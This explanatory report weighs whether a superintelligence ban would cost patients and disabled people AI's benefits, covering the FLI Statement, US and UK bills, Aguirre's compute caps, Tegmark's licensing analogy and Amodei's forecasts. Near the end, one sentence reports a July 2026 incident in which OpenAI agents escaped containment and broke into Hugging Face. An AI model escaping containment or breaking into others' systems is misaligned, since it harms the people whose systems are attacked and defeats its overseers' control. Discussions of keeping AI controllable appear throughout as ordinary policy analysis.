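# Would a Ban on Superintelligence Cost Us the Medical and Accessibility Benefits of AI?

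## What a superintelligence ban is, and what counts as narrow AI

Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. No one has publicly demonstrated such a system, though several of the largest AI companies say they are trying to build one. A superintelligence ban is a law or treaty that would forbid them from doing so. Some proposed bans also cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that roughly matches humans across most cognitive tasks. AGI may soon exist. When OpenAI released its model Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

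The word is also used more loosely. That same month, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that artificial intelligence would now be called "super intelligence", as the Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. An official document with "super intelligence" in its title may therefore be about ordinary chatbots.

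The best-known call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Bloomberg Law covered the short statement and its long list of signatories on 22 October 2025 in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement begins by saying that innovative AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity". It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", and calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in".

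So the prohibition could be lifted. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The conditions for lifting it are vague, though. The text names no body that would certify the consensus, and "buy-in" could mean a poll, a referendum or a vote in a legislature. The policy writer Dean Ball and others objected at the time that the signatories had not explained how a moratorium would work. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus is a way of getting people to work out the details. That is a fair defence of an open letter, but it is less comfort to a patient, because a prohibition with no clear way to end it is hard to tell from a permanent one.

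The signatories are an unusual mix. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on* (Hardin, 2026), a press release that the Future of Life Institute's website now dates to March 2026, lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry and Stephen Fry. The public could also sign, and the institute has counted more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The institute also released a US poll in which 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went further, claiming that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure seems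 to include everyone except the 5% who chose unregulated development as it stands, which is a weaker finding than his claim.

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the UK Parliament to ban superintelligence. The government declined to support it, even after more than 70 MPs and peers asked it to (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Two weeks later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The American bill had poor prospects under a Republican majority, but the Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Representative Yassamin Ansari, an early backer of the bill, wants a ban at the top of the party's agenda "on day 1", according to The Standard's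 *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

Opponents reply that a ban would harm sick people. Townhall's opinion column *If Whoever Wins AI Wins, Why Are We Preventing It From Reaching* (2026), for example, warns that slowing AI would mean missed insights, late diagnoses and people going without tools they want. It also complains, reasonably, that politicians lump very different technologies together, but its own examples are just as mixed. Two are specialised tools: Queen of Hearts, a program that reads heart tracings and recognises heart attacks that conventional criteria miss, and AlphaGenome, a Google model of how changes in DNA may affect gene regulation. The third, OpenAI's case study of antibiotic research, involves a general-purpose model, the kind of system that worries the campaigners.

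Hardly anyone in the debate objects to specialised AI tools. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who signed the Statement, wants people to "rapidly develop powerful AI tools that help cure diseases". Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, the campaign group behind the UK bill, writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the ban is "not about AI in general". The disagreement is over whether people can have these tools without superintelligence, and over what would happen to the many systems in between.

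### Three properties behind "narrow" and "general"

Narrow AI is a system built and trained for one task or one kind of data. How well a system performs, how many kinds of task it covers, and how far it acts on its own vary separately. People tend to confuse them, taking "narrow" to mean weak and "general" to mean powerful.

| System | Performance | Breadth | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram reader | Close to a trained radiologist at one judgement | One kind of image | Sets no steps of its own; the hospital decides whether a doctor checks it |
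| AlphaFold | Far beyond any unaided human | One kind of prediction | None |
| Chatbot asked about symptoms | Uneven | Nearly anything a person can put in words or a picture | Low: it answers and the person decides |
| Autonomous research agent | Uneven, and improving fast | As wide as the model inside it | High: it chooses its own steps |

Mammogram-reading software scores breast X-rays by how suspicious they look. It can't usefully interpret an X-ray of a broken wrist. How far it acts alone depends partly on the hospital, which can use the score as a second opinion beside a radiologist's or let the software clear low-scoring scans that no doctor then sees. The second arrangement may or may not be wise, but even then the software pursues no goal and simply scores the next image. Campaigners for a ban mostly fear systems that decide for themselves what to do next, which is different from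 software whose output nobody checks.

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Biologists want the shape because it governs what the protein does and where a drug might attach. Finding it in the laboratory can take months or years for a single protein, and no human can read it off the sequence. Biologists still judge AlphaFold's predictions against laboratory measurements. AlphaFold is better than any person at this kind of prediction, but it cannot do unrelated tasks such as summarising a letter.

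Superintelligence, as the Statement's signatories use the word, requires both superhuman performance and breadth. Chess programs have been stronger than the best human players for decades, but they are narrow, and no campaigner proposes to outlaw them. Even a perfect version of AlphaFold would fall outside the definition because it would still be narrow.

The chatbot stands out for its breadth. Someone can ask it about chest pain and then about a tax form, and a blind user can have it read a medicine label aloud from a photograph. Its answers range from excellent to wrong. As with the mammogram reader and AlphaFold, people ask it a question and then decide what to do. All three are tool AI, which can be narrow or broad. Tool AI gives people answers or performs bounded tasks under their direction, and it pursues no goals of its own.

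A research agent is given a goal rather than a question. If asked to find a molecule that blocks a certain enzyme, it might spend hours or days searching the literature, writing and running code, and using the results to choose its next experiment. It usually runs the same sort of model as a chatbot, but in a loop with access to software, so a company may be able to turn a chatbot into a research agent without changing the model itself.

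Autonomy does not guarantee competence either. In the autumn of 2025, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI tested agents on real commissioned work in fields such as architecture, product design and video games. The best agent fully automated 2.5% of the projects, but that result is now old. Del Schlangen's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (Reason, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in the research itself.

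AI's share in discoveries has shifted too. A commentary from the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2023) argued that celebrated AI discoveries were the work of scientists who had recast old problems into a form that AI could handle. That describes AlphaFold well, but it fits a later claim less well. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he believes he has found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, while working with the company's general chatbot. Nobody had verified the proof when Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported the claim. A person was still at the centre of the work, but the AI was not a specialised program.

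Definitions of superintelligence give different weight to the three properties. The Statement leaves out autonomy, but Sanders described superintelligence as a mind "capable of operating independently beyond our control", and Miotti writes of "fully autonomous" swarms. The institute's press release sets the threshold at outperforming all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the Statement sets it at "essentially all". A model that beat everyone at most tasks but did very badly at a few would meet the first threshold and not the second, and today's models are uneven in this way. The legal texts differ more from the Statement. In the US, the sponsors' early summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which includes AGI. ControlAI's draft for the UK, the *Artificial Superintelligence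 Security Bill*, defines the banned system by its capacity to endanger national security by overcoming the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police, and has no test of breadth.

### Where general-purpose models come from

A general-purpose model is trained on broad data so that people can use it for many tasks. Training means running enormous quantities of text, code and images through a program and gradually adjusting billions of numbers inside it until it predicts the material well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. The model picks up medical knowledge from the same data, so developers don't have to add it separately. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models.

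Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written as a power of ten. The figure 10^25, a one followed by 25 zeros, recurs in policy. A recent data-centre chip performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second, so ten thousand of them at full capacity would reach 10^25 in a million seconds, or eleven and a half days. Real training runs take longer because they waste a good deal of that capacity. Legislators like this measure because a company can count operations before anyone knows what the finished model can do. According to The Standard, the House version of the US bill uses 10^25 to identify the "advanced" systems whose development would pause. A capability ceiling is a rule of this kind, which allows AI up to a stated level of ability or compute and forbids anything above it.

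Compute does not directly measure any of the three properties. It serves as a proxy because chatbot-style models trained with more compute have generally performed better and on a wider range of tasks. But the same amount of compute spent on protein sequences would produce a biological model, which predicts or designs molecules and cannot hold a conversation.

Fine-tuning also makes it harder to say what counts as narrow AI. It means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of data, which costs far less than starting from nothing. A company might fine-tune a general-purpose model on radiology reports and sell hospitals an assistant that drafts them. Radiologists would use it as a narrow tool, but it is still a general-purpose model and may retain much of what the original could do. AlphaFold, by contrast, was not built from a general-purpose model. A ban could therefore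 affect these two kinds of medical AI quite differently, because the radiology assistant improves mainly when general-purpose models do, while AlphaFold was developed independently of them.

### Losing a benefit and waiting for it

"Patients would pay" can mean that a ban delays a benefit or that patients forfeit it entirely. If a hypothetical treatment would save 100,000 lives a year, a five-year delay would lead to 500,000 deaths that the treatment could have prevented, while forfeiting it would lead to 100,000 such deaths every year from then on. For an individual there can be no difference, since someone who dies in the third year of the delay never gets the treatment either way.

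Forfeiture is also much harder to establish than delay, because it requires that scientists could never find the treatment without the forbidden system, no matter how long they worked with ordinary tools. If any other route exists, the loss is a delay, though perhaps a long one. The proposals differ on this point. The Statement's signatories want a prohibition with conditions for lifting it, so on paper they are asking for a delay. The US bill, as the Associated Press described it in the Los Angeles Times, combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on the most advanced systems below it. That would mean forfeiting whatever only superintelligence could provide, and delaying whatever the next generation of general-purpose models could provide until a new federal department wrote its rules.

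How much patients and disabled people would lose under a ban depends on whether the benefits need general capability or can come from specialised systems, whether any of them need superintelligence, and whether a rule can distinguish between these systems. If specialised tools are enough, the loss would be small so long as the ban is competently drafted. If the benefits come from today's general-purpose models, the loss would be small in principle but possibly large in practice, depending on where the law draws the line and who has to prove which side of it a system is on. The loss would be unavoidable, however well the ban was drafted, only if the important cures need superintelligence itself. Schlangen's objection to the US bill is about its drafting. He argues that, by its sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits that the bill would outlaw.

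## The case that a ban would cost medicine and accessibility little

Supporters of a ban seldom explain step by step why patients would lose little from it, but most rely on the same four claims.

1. The benefits people want from AI are specific, such as a cure or a more accurate scan reading. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, wants "specific AI tools that can help cure diseases", as Hardin quotes him.
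2. Specialised or limited systems can provide those benefits. Mary-Anne Williams, an AI researcher at UNSW Sydney who also signed, writes in Asia Times that medical breakthroughs do not require "an uncontrollable superintelligence".
3. The danger lies in systems that are general, autonomous and superhuman all at once. Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, says "the most acute risks" come from that combination, as Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human*.
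4. A law can therefore forbid those systems and leave the benefits in place. Max Tegmark told a Lisbon conference that "tool AI" promised an inspiring future without AGI, which he called "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable", according to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024).

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that researchers at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the dangers of advanced AI, had overlooked the difference between an agent and a tool. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which displays the best route and leaves the driver to decide whether to follow it. Karnofsky thought far more powerful AI could work the same way, calculating the best action and explaining it to a person instead of carrying it out.

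Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early writing on nanotechnology, proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI could develop as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task. The collection could eventually do almost anything, including build new services, so Drexler was describing another route to superhuman ability. Anyone who uses his idea to defend a ban has to say whether the whole collection would count as superintelligence. Aguirre warned that enough well-made networks, correctly connected, might add up to superhuman general-purpose AI, though he expected the result to be easier to manage than a single giant model.

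### Aguirre's Gate

Aguirre has written the most detailed version of the case. In a November 2023 paper, he asked governments to close "the Gate" to superhuman general-purpose AI and claimed that people can get nearly all the benefits they want without building it. He later reworked the paper into *Keep the Future Human*.

The Gate would cap AI capability mainly by limiting computing. The 2023 version used 10^25 operations as an example of a training limit. GPT-4 took about twice that, by an estimate Aguirre cites, so that limit would have stopped anyone from training a comparable model in the same way. In 2025 he proposed 10^27, more than any developer was then known to have used, along with a cap on how fast a model may run. The difference matters to patients because the lower limit would have held general-purpose models below what people already had, while the higher one left room for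 growth.

Aguirre's "Tool AI" includes both narrow systems and general-purpose models that perform at about the level of an ordinary person, all under human control. He would also regulate a highly capable general model less strictly if it is passive, meaning that it answers questions but does not act. A chatbot that reads a medicine label to a blind user would probably be legal under his proposal, so the fact that disabled people rely on general models is not an argument against it. An opponent would have to show that disabled people need models well beyond the ones he would allow.

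He would forbid "full AGI" and anything beyond it. He defines full AGI as AI that performs essentially all cognitive tasks at or above the level of top human experts. That threshold is higher than the usual meaning of AGI and close to what the Statement's signatories call superintelligence.

The 2023 paper discussed nine things people hope to get from superhuman AI. Four were technologies that Aguirre thought humanity would struggle to manage if they arrived suddenly. Two amounted to a superhuman system telling people what to do, which he did not count as a benefit. He added a tenth item that he thought was missing, which was power for whoever builds the system first. His objections cover much of the list, but they don't apply well to cures, which almost everyone wants and few people think would also do harm.

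*Keep The Future Human* makes its direct argument about medicine in its ninth chapter, *Engineering the future*, which gives three reasons to expect that "we may lose surprisingly little". People have barely begun to use existing models, some of the most capable systems are narrow and need little computing, and medicine already has researchers, who need better tools rather than replacements. To support the first reason, the essay quotes Michael Webb, an economist formerly at DeepMind, who thought that models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of growth even if nobody ever trained a bigger one. That is a guess about the economy and provides little evidence about cancer. The second reason is much stronger, because AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, so almost any limit aimed at frontier models would leave it unaffected.

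### What each claim has to show

Reading a scan is a specific task, and a later biopsy can show whether the reading was right. Aguirre thinks developers can probably train a narrow system to beat humans at nearly any "discrete well-defined task", because they can score performance on it and train the system to raise that score. A cure for Alzheimer's disease is a specific goal, but nobody knows which tasks would lead to it. Some of the likely steps, such as predicting how a molecule binds to a protein, are easy to score, but deciding which theory of the disease to pursue is not. Supporters of a ban would leave that decision to scientists, so they need to show both that the tools work and that scientists with good tools would find a cure.

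The claim that people want specific things is harder to defend for accessibility. A blind person may want to read a menu, a letter from the council and the display on an unfamiliar oven in one afternoon. Developers could in principle build a program for each, but much of the benefit comes from not having to know in advance what one will need to read. The argument that disabled people would lose little from a ban therefore depends on the general-purpose models that Aguirre would permit, whereas the argument about medical scans does not.

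The claim that "specialised or limited" systems are enough combines two claims, that narrow AI can do the job and that general-purpose models can do it at roughly their present level. AlphaFold supports the first for one step in biology, but it isn't evidence that today's chatbots are good enough for everything else. The evidence differs between diagnosis, drug discovery and assistive technology, and success in one area doesn't establish that such systems are enough in the others.

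Aguirre himself gives driving as a counterexample. It looks like a narrow task, and fairly small AI systems do it fairly reliably, but Keep The Future Human concedes that making them reliable enough to be safe takes extensive knowledge of the world. Much of medicine could turn out the same way. A program that recommends doses may be right nearly always and still fail when a patient has misunderstood the question. As a remedy, Aguirre suggests that developers spend perhaps half of an allowed computing budget on a general model and the rest on making it superhuman in a narrow field. That design would be attractive for a hospital, but it makes specialised AI much harder to distinguish from general AI.

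The defenders of tools don't believe that all narrow systems are safe, either. Aguirre says in a footnote that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules "even if narrow and passive". Tegmark has said much the same about advanced AI for designing proteins and DNA. These systems are closely related to the tools that drug researchers use. A ban confined to superintelligence would not affect them, but the wider schemes that Aguirre and Tegmark favour would, and researchers could face audits and delays for reasons unrelated to superintelligence.

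The last step in the argument, that banning the dangerous systems would preserve the benefits, depends on how the rule counts computing. Aguirre's 2023 version counts all the computing that went into any existing network used to build a new one. Under that rule, if a frontier model is over the limit, an assistant fine-tuned from it to draft radiology reports is over the limit too, however narrow its job.

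Computing limits also become outdated. Aguirre cites research in which the computing needed for a given performance at image recognition fell 2.5-fold every year. If the most capable models improved at that rate, regulators would have to lower a limit of 10^27 operations to about 10^25 within five years to keep the strongest permitted model from becoming more capable. AlphaFold, which by his figures used roughly 2 × 10^20 operations, would still be far below the limit. Developers of general-purpose assistants could go on making them cheaper but not much more capable, so people who rely on them would keep what they had but miss most later improvements in capability.

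### Whether "tool" does all the work

If "tool" means AI that stays under control, the claim that people can safely have the benefits of tools is true only by definition, because any system that turned out to be dangerous would not count as a tool. Tegmark comes close to making this claim when he talks of "controllable tools that can cure cancer" in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a podcast debate from late 2025. Nobody has a tool that can cure cancer, and calling one controllable does not show that it is possible.

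The objection to the slogan is fair, but a definition of "tool" that leaves out safety can answer it. Karnofsky's did, because it depended on whether the program or the person acts. Under such a definition, tools may or may not be enough. An AI that runs a laboratory for months and sets its own aims would not be a tool. If the best new drugs require such a system, the case that a ban would sacrifice little fails, at least for those drugs.

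Aguirre defines a tool partly by its limits and partly by a guarantee. He wants people to make the key decisions. Where a system acts on its own, he wants a justified numerical estimate of the probability that it will go wrong, as engineers provide in other safety-critical fields. One way to provide a guarantee is to prove mathematically that a program has some property, for example that a human can always shut it down. Keep The Future Human says that such proofs are possible now for quite short programs and simple properties, but that extending them to AI itself is "a very ambitious program".

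This demand largely doesn't apply to the chatbots that people ask about their symptoms, because they only answer. It does apply to research agents, and a proof that works for short programs is far from a guarantee for an agent. So on a strict reading of Aguirre's standard, a company could offer medical advice by chatbot but might have to wait years before it could use an agent for drug discovery. He also admits that developers may find it hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Whether AI tools can be kept from becoming autonomous is a separate dispute, and calling them tools doesn't settle it.

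### Licensing AI like a drug

In The Cognitive Revolution's debate, Tegmark argued that a law need not define superintelligence, because it could treat AI as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats medicines. A company that wants to sell a drug runs trials to measure its benefits and side effects, then gives the results to independent experts with no money at stake, who decide whether the drug does more good than harm. Tegmark's example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He said it would have been foolish to respond with a rule against medicines that cause missing limbs, since the next drug might damage the kidneys instead. Regulators require the company to provide evidence of safety in general.

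Tegmark's scheme would sort AI by risk, much as regulators are stricter with new opioids than with cough medicine. Translation software would face hardly any requirements. Developers of a powerful general system would have to make a quantitative case that, among other things, they could control it. He expects that nobody could yet make that case for superintelligence, so the race to build it would stall without an explicit ban. He also predicts a flood of new medical treatments, because companies would compete to meet the standards.

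His opponent in the debate was Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Ball replied that regulators ask aircraft makers for specific statements about a plane's parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, rather than proof that it will never crash. Nobody knows the equivalent statements for a model that can do almost anything, he said. He also expected a licensing body to expand its role. If it could refuse a model that might overthrow the government, people with a stake in the existing economy would press it to refuse models that might eliminate jobs. It could then refuse a very useful medical model on those grounds.

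Ball also criticized the FDA, arguing that its procedures were built around testing one drug on a large population and fit badly with treatments tailored to one patient's cancer. Even the podcast's host, who signed the Statement, disliked the idea of an FDA for AI and said he might "hold my nose and go for it" if nothing better were available.

The comparison with drug licensing is a good argument about who should have to prove what, but it is much weaker as reassurance for patients. Licensing deliberately delays medicines, and some people die waiting. Most countries accept this because untested drugs also kill. Tegmark is right that a graded system could let a scan reader through quickly. A general-purpose assistant would be harder to approve, because its developer would have to make a safety case for nearly everything people might do with it. Tegmark said he would be happy to start with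 one light requirement, a good case that the system will not overthrow the US government. If regulators stopped there, the assistant would probably pass. Ball objects that they wouldn't, and Tegmark conceded in the debate that such decisions could become very political.

### Whether superintelligence would bring the cures

A ban would also sacrifice little if superintelligence could not deliver the promised benefits. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, an unsigned draft chapter on Stellenbosch University's website, argues that intelligence is not a single scale on which more is always better. Bats and caterpillars each have the abilities that suit their lives, and a mind superior in every respect might calculate for so long that its answers came too late. A useful system would have to be more limited and tuned to human problems, and nobody has explained how its extra abilities would solve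 them. Many of the great problems persist because people will not act together, and a cleverer plan would not make them cooperate.

The chapter is mainly about climate change, and its argument only partly carries over to medicine. Getting existing vaccines to poor countries depends largely on money and cooperation, so the chapter's point holds there. But pancreatic cancer kills people mainly because doctors lack a good treatment, and greater intelligence might well help find one. The author also relies on research from 2024 or earlier about the weaknesses of language models, which have improved a great deal since.

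If nobody can build superintelligence, a ban would have no effect on cures or safety. A ban matters to patients only if the technology is possible, and then it is hard to be confident that the technology would be useless for medicine. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the draft's author argues that greater intelligence requires greater autonomy, because a system that solves problems humans cannot solve must be free to set goals and look for its own information. If that is right, the systems with the most to offer medicine would also be the ones campaigners most want to forbid, which is a problem for people who want both safety and cures.

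In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre writes, "Yes, it will take longer to get immortality and the cure to all diseases," and calls this a real cost. He argues that humanity can build the more powerful systems later, once it knows how to do so safely, and that "almost everyone" will still benefit. Tegmark talks of waiting 20 years if necessary. Both men are describing a delay that would be long for anyone who is already ill.

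The signatories do not all see it that way. In Hardin's release, Bengio discusses how to "safely advance toward superintelligence", which implies he expects to want it eventually. But the historian Yuval Noah Harari calls it "completely unnecessary", and Stephen Fry says there is "simply no need" for it. People who think superintelligence is unnecessary have little reason to work on the conditions for lifting a ban.

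## The case that a ban would cost medicine and accessibility a great deal

While some people call superintelligence unnecessary, the heads of the companies trying to build it say it could end most disease. Opponents of a ban rely on that promise, but two of their other arguments could hold even if it is exaggerated. They say that any ban would also cover useful systems well short of superintelligence, and that people who are already ill cannot wait. These arguments concern different kinds of AI, so a ban could do serious harm in one way and very little in another.

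### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gives the most detailed account of what AI could do for medicine. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and used to do research in biology, writes about "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could use a computer as a person does, work alone for days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment. Its developer could run millions of copies, each at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

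Amodei describes an AI system that would do everything a biologist does, including choosing experiments, directing people or robots to run them, and inventing new ways to measure cells. This is his reply to biologists' common objection that AI can analyse data but can't make bad data good. He thinks about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools that other researchers then use, such as cheap genome sequencing or CRISPR, a technique for editing genes.

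Amodei argues that greater intelligence could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent. The same few people often make them repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. The successful projects were often small and short of support, so money doesn't seem to have been the main constraint. Many could also have come earlier. He gives the example of CRISPR, which scientists had known of in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn into a general gene editor.

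The example is weaker than it looks. Biologists noticed the odd DNA sequences in the 1980s but didn't prove until 2007 that bacteria use them against viruses. Gene editing followed within about six years. Most of the delay was in working out what the sequences did, which researchers managed partly by comparing them with databases of viral DNA that hardly existed in the 1980s. A cleverer biologist might have worked this out sooner, but probably not 20 years sooner.

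Amodei uses the tenfold figure to forecast that powerful AI would fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He doesn't predict a greater speedup because experiments take time and some must wait for the results of others. He expects cancer cases and deaths to fall by 95% or more, doctors to prevent Alzheimer's disease and cure most mental illness, and the human lifespan perhaps to double. He admits that he didn't use a rigorous method to make this list.

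He says cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. If that continued, they would fall by about 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100. Compressing that progress into a shorter time would therefore save an enormous number of lives, but a 95% reduction would require improving on the trend.

Amodei thinks human biologists would need 50 to 100 years to make the same progress without powerful AI, and he says they are already on track to eliminate most cancer this century. By his account, then, a ban would delay most of these cures rather than prevent them. But the delay could last for decades, and many people now in middle age would die before it ended.

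Campaigners would probably want to forbid the system that Amodei describes. It is more skilled than the most capable humans, so it comes close to the Statement's definition of superintelligence, and Aguirre's Gate would stop it too. His essay is therefore a problem for anyone who claims that medicine would lose little from a ban. A commenter in LessWrong's discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objected that Amodei seems to assume AI only a bit smarter than the best humans, without explaining why progress would stop there. Amodei's answer, in a footnote, is that powerful AI would probably help to build even more powerful AI, but that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. If so, medicine has much less to gain from the vastly superhuman AI that campaigners fear most, and patients would lose less from a ban set far above the level of the best human experts than from one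 set at that level.

Amodei has a commercial interest in the forecast, because Anthropic sells the models that would do the work. Townhall reported in September 2026 that the company has since set up its own biology laboratories for drug discovery. He raised the problem himself, writing that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about benefits. He is also an awkward ally for opponents of regulation, because he wrote in January 2026 that the same country of geniuses might be "the single most serious national security threat" in a century, according to Fortune (2026), and has since called for slower gains in capability.

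### Ten gigawatts

In *Abundant Intelligence*, a blog post from September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "Maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer." Ten gigawatts is roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. He added that the same capacity might instead provide a personal tutor for every student on earth, and that a world short of computing would have to choose between the two.

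Altman's post gives no reason to think ten gigawatts is the right amount, or that computing is what cancer research lacks. Cancer specialists were cautious about the claim, according to Storyboard18's *Sam Altman says AI could one day cure cancer* (2025). Altman also wrote that more compute was "the literal key to increasing revenue" and promised news about financing. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says scaling up compute is the "literal key"* connects the post to Nvidia's planned $100 billion investment in OpenAI, which critics called circular because OpenAI would spend the money on Nvidia's chips.

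Even if Altman is right, his claim has little to do with superintelligence. Gigawatts measure how much computing a company can run, and it could use ten gigawatts to run today's chatbots or biological models without building anything superhuman. He assumes that AI will keep improving, but his argument applies mainly to limits on computing. It would be a better reply to Bernie Sanders' earlier call to halt data centre construction than to his bill.

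Joel Thayer, an adviser at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, uses the computing argument against the companies. In Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), he asks which diseases AI has cured in the two years since Amodei's essay. The question is a little unfair, because Amodei's forecast counts only from when powerful AI exists. Thayer wants developers to spend at least 75% of their computing power on serving businesses, researchers and the public, and less on AI that builds its own successors. He also wants the Genesis Mission, the federal government's programme for using AI in science, to cure cancer before Trump's term ends, which he calls "very doable". That is even faster than Amodei's forecast, and Thayer offers little evidence that it is possible. But his plan depends on existing systems being able to do the work, and someone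 who believed they could would have little medical reason to oppose a ban on superintelligence.

Others doubt that computing or intelligence is the main thing missing. Emilia Javorsky, a physician, argues in the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* (2026) that executives are selling a false promise to justify a dangerous race. She has a stake too, since she works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement. In *F Cancer*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, agrees with much of her case and calls Amodei's forecast for lifespan ridiculous. But he thinks she underrates the importance of better algorithms. He says beating cancer will also take "deeper forms of artificial intelligence" that can reason about chemistry, physics and biology, and he wants them soon. So someone can reject the hype and still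 believe that today's AI isn't good enough. The AI Marcus wants might be a specialised system, though, which no one proposes to ban as superintelligence.

### Catching useful systems

In early September 2026, Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), responded to the newly announced Sanders and Casar bill. ITIF is a think tank that has received funding from technology companies. Castro said that more capable systems could speed up medical breakthroughs, and that "a sweeping ban on future advances" would sacrifice much of that potential based on predictions. He added that China would continue anyway, so the United States would lose its lead without removing the risk.

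Castro himself does not mention superintelligence. He defends progress in general, which makes the bill sound broader than it was, but he had some reason to worry. The early summary, which Food & Water Watch sent its supporters in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, covered AI that only matched human performance. When the sponsors unveiled the bill later that month, they defined superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. This narrowed the ban, but they kept the pause on advanced AI. Castro's complaint applies mainly to the pause, which would make researchers wait longer for better general-purpose models however the law defined superintelligence.

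His point about China weakens his point about medicine. If Chinese companies built these systems and found cures with them, patients elsewhere would probably still get the drugs, as they now get drugs from other countries, though with a delay.

Townhall's September column argues that alarm about frontier models could also do less direct harm, by scaring patients, hospitals and investors away from ordinary medical software even if no law touches it. The FDA had authorised 1,614 medical devices that use AI by June 2026, so many products could be affected. But a survey cited in the column suggests that doctors had not been scared away by the spring. In March, the American Medical Association found that 76% of physicians saw advantages in AI for patient care, up from 65% a few years earlier. The column also cites a 2023 estimate by economists that wider use of AI could save $200 billion to $360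 billion a year in US healthcare. The estimate was based on technology that already existed, so the savings don't depend on superintelligence or even on newer chatbots.

Dean Ball argues more carefully that a ban would cover useful systems. In The Cognitive Revolution's debate, he described an AI that has largely solved mathematics, compressed a century of science into a decade, and become better than any person at coding and legal reasoning. He expected such a system by about 2030 and thought it could exist without threatening anyone, but it is hard to define superintelligence in a way that excludes it. In practice, he said, legislators would allow GPT-6 and then forbid GPT-7 because it seemed too scary. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 under the name Astra, so the next model would be the one forbidden in Ball's example.

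The useful scientist Ball described may have partly arrived early. Unreleased systems from OpenAI and Anthropic have resolved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, according to Thayer's column. But it has become harder to assume that such a scientist would be harmless, because in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

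Ball also objects that a ban might never end. The Statement's signatories want the prohibition to last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely. Ball replied that researchers can't settle this by speculating and would have to build the system, or large parts of it, and test it in a constrained setting. If the law forbids that, researchers can't gather the evidence needed to lift the ban, and patients lose benefits that the signatories only meant to delay.

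Governments could allow one authorised project to do the research. Ball foresaw this and thought the result would be a monopoly, perhaps run by a cartel of governments, which could be dangerous in its own right. The monopoly would also control any medicines the system discovered.

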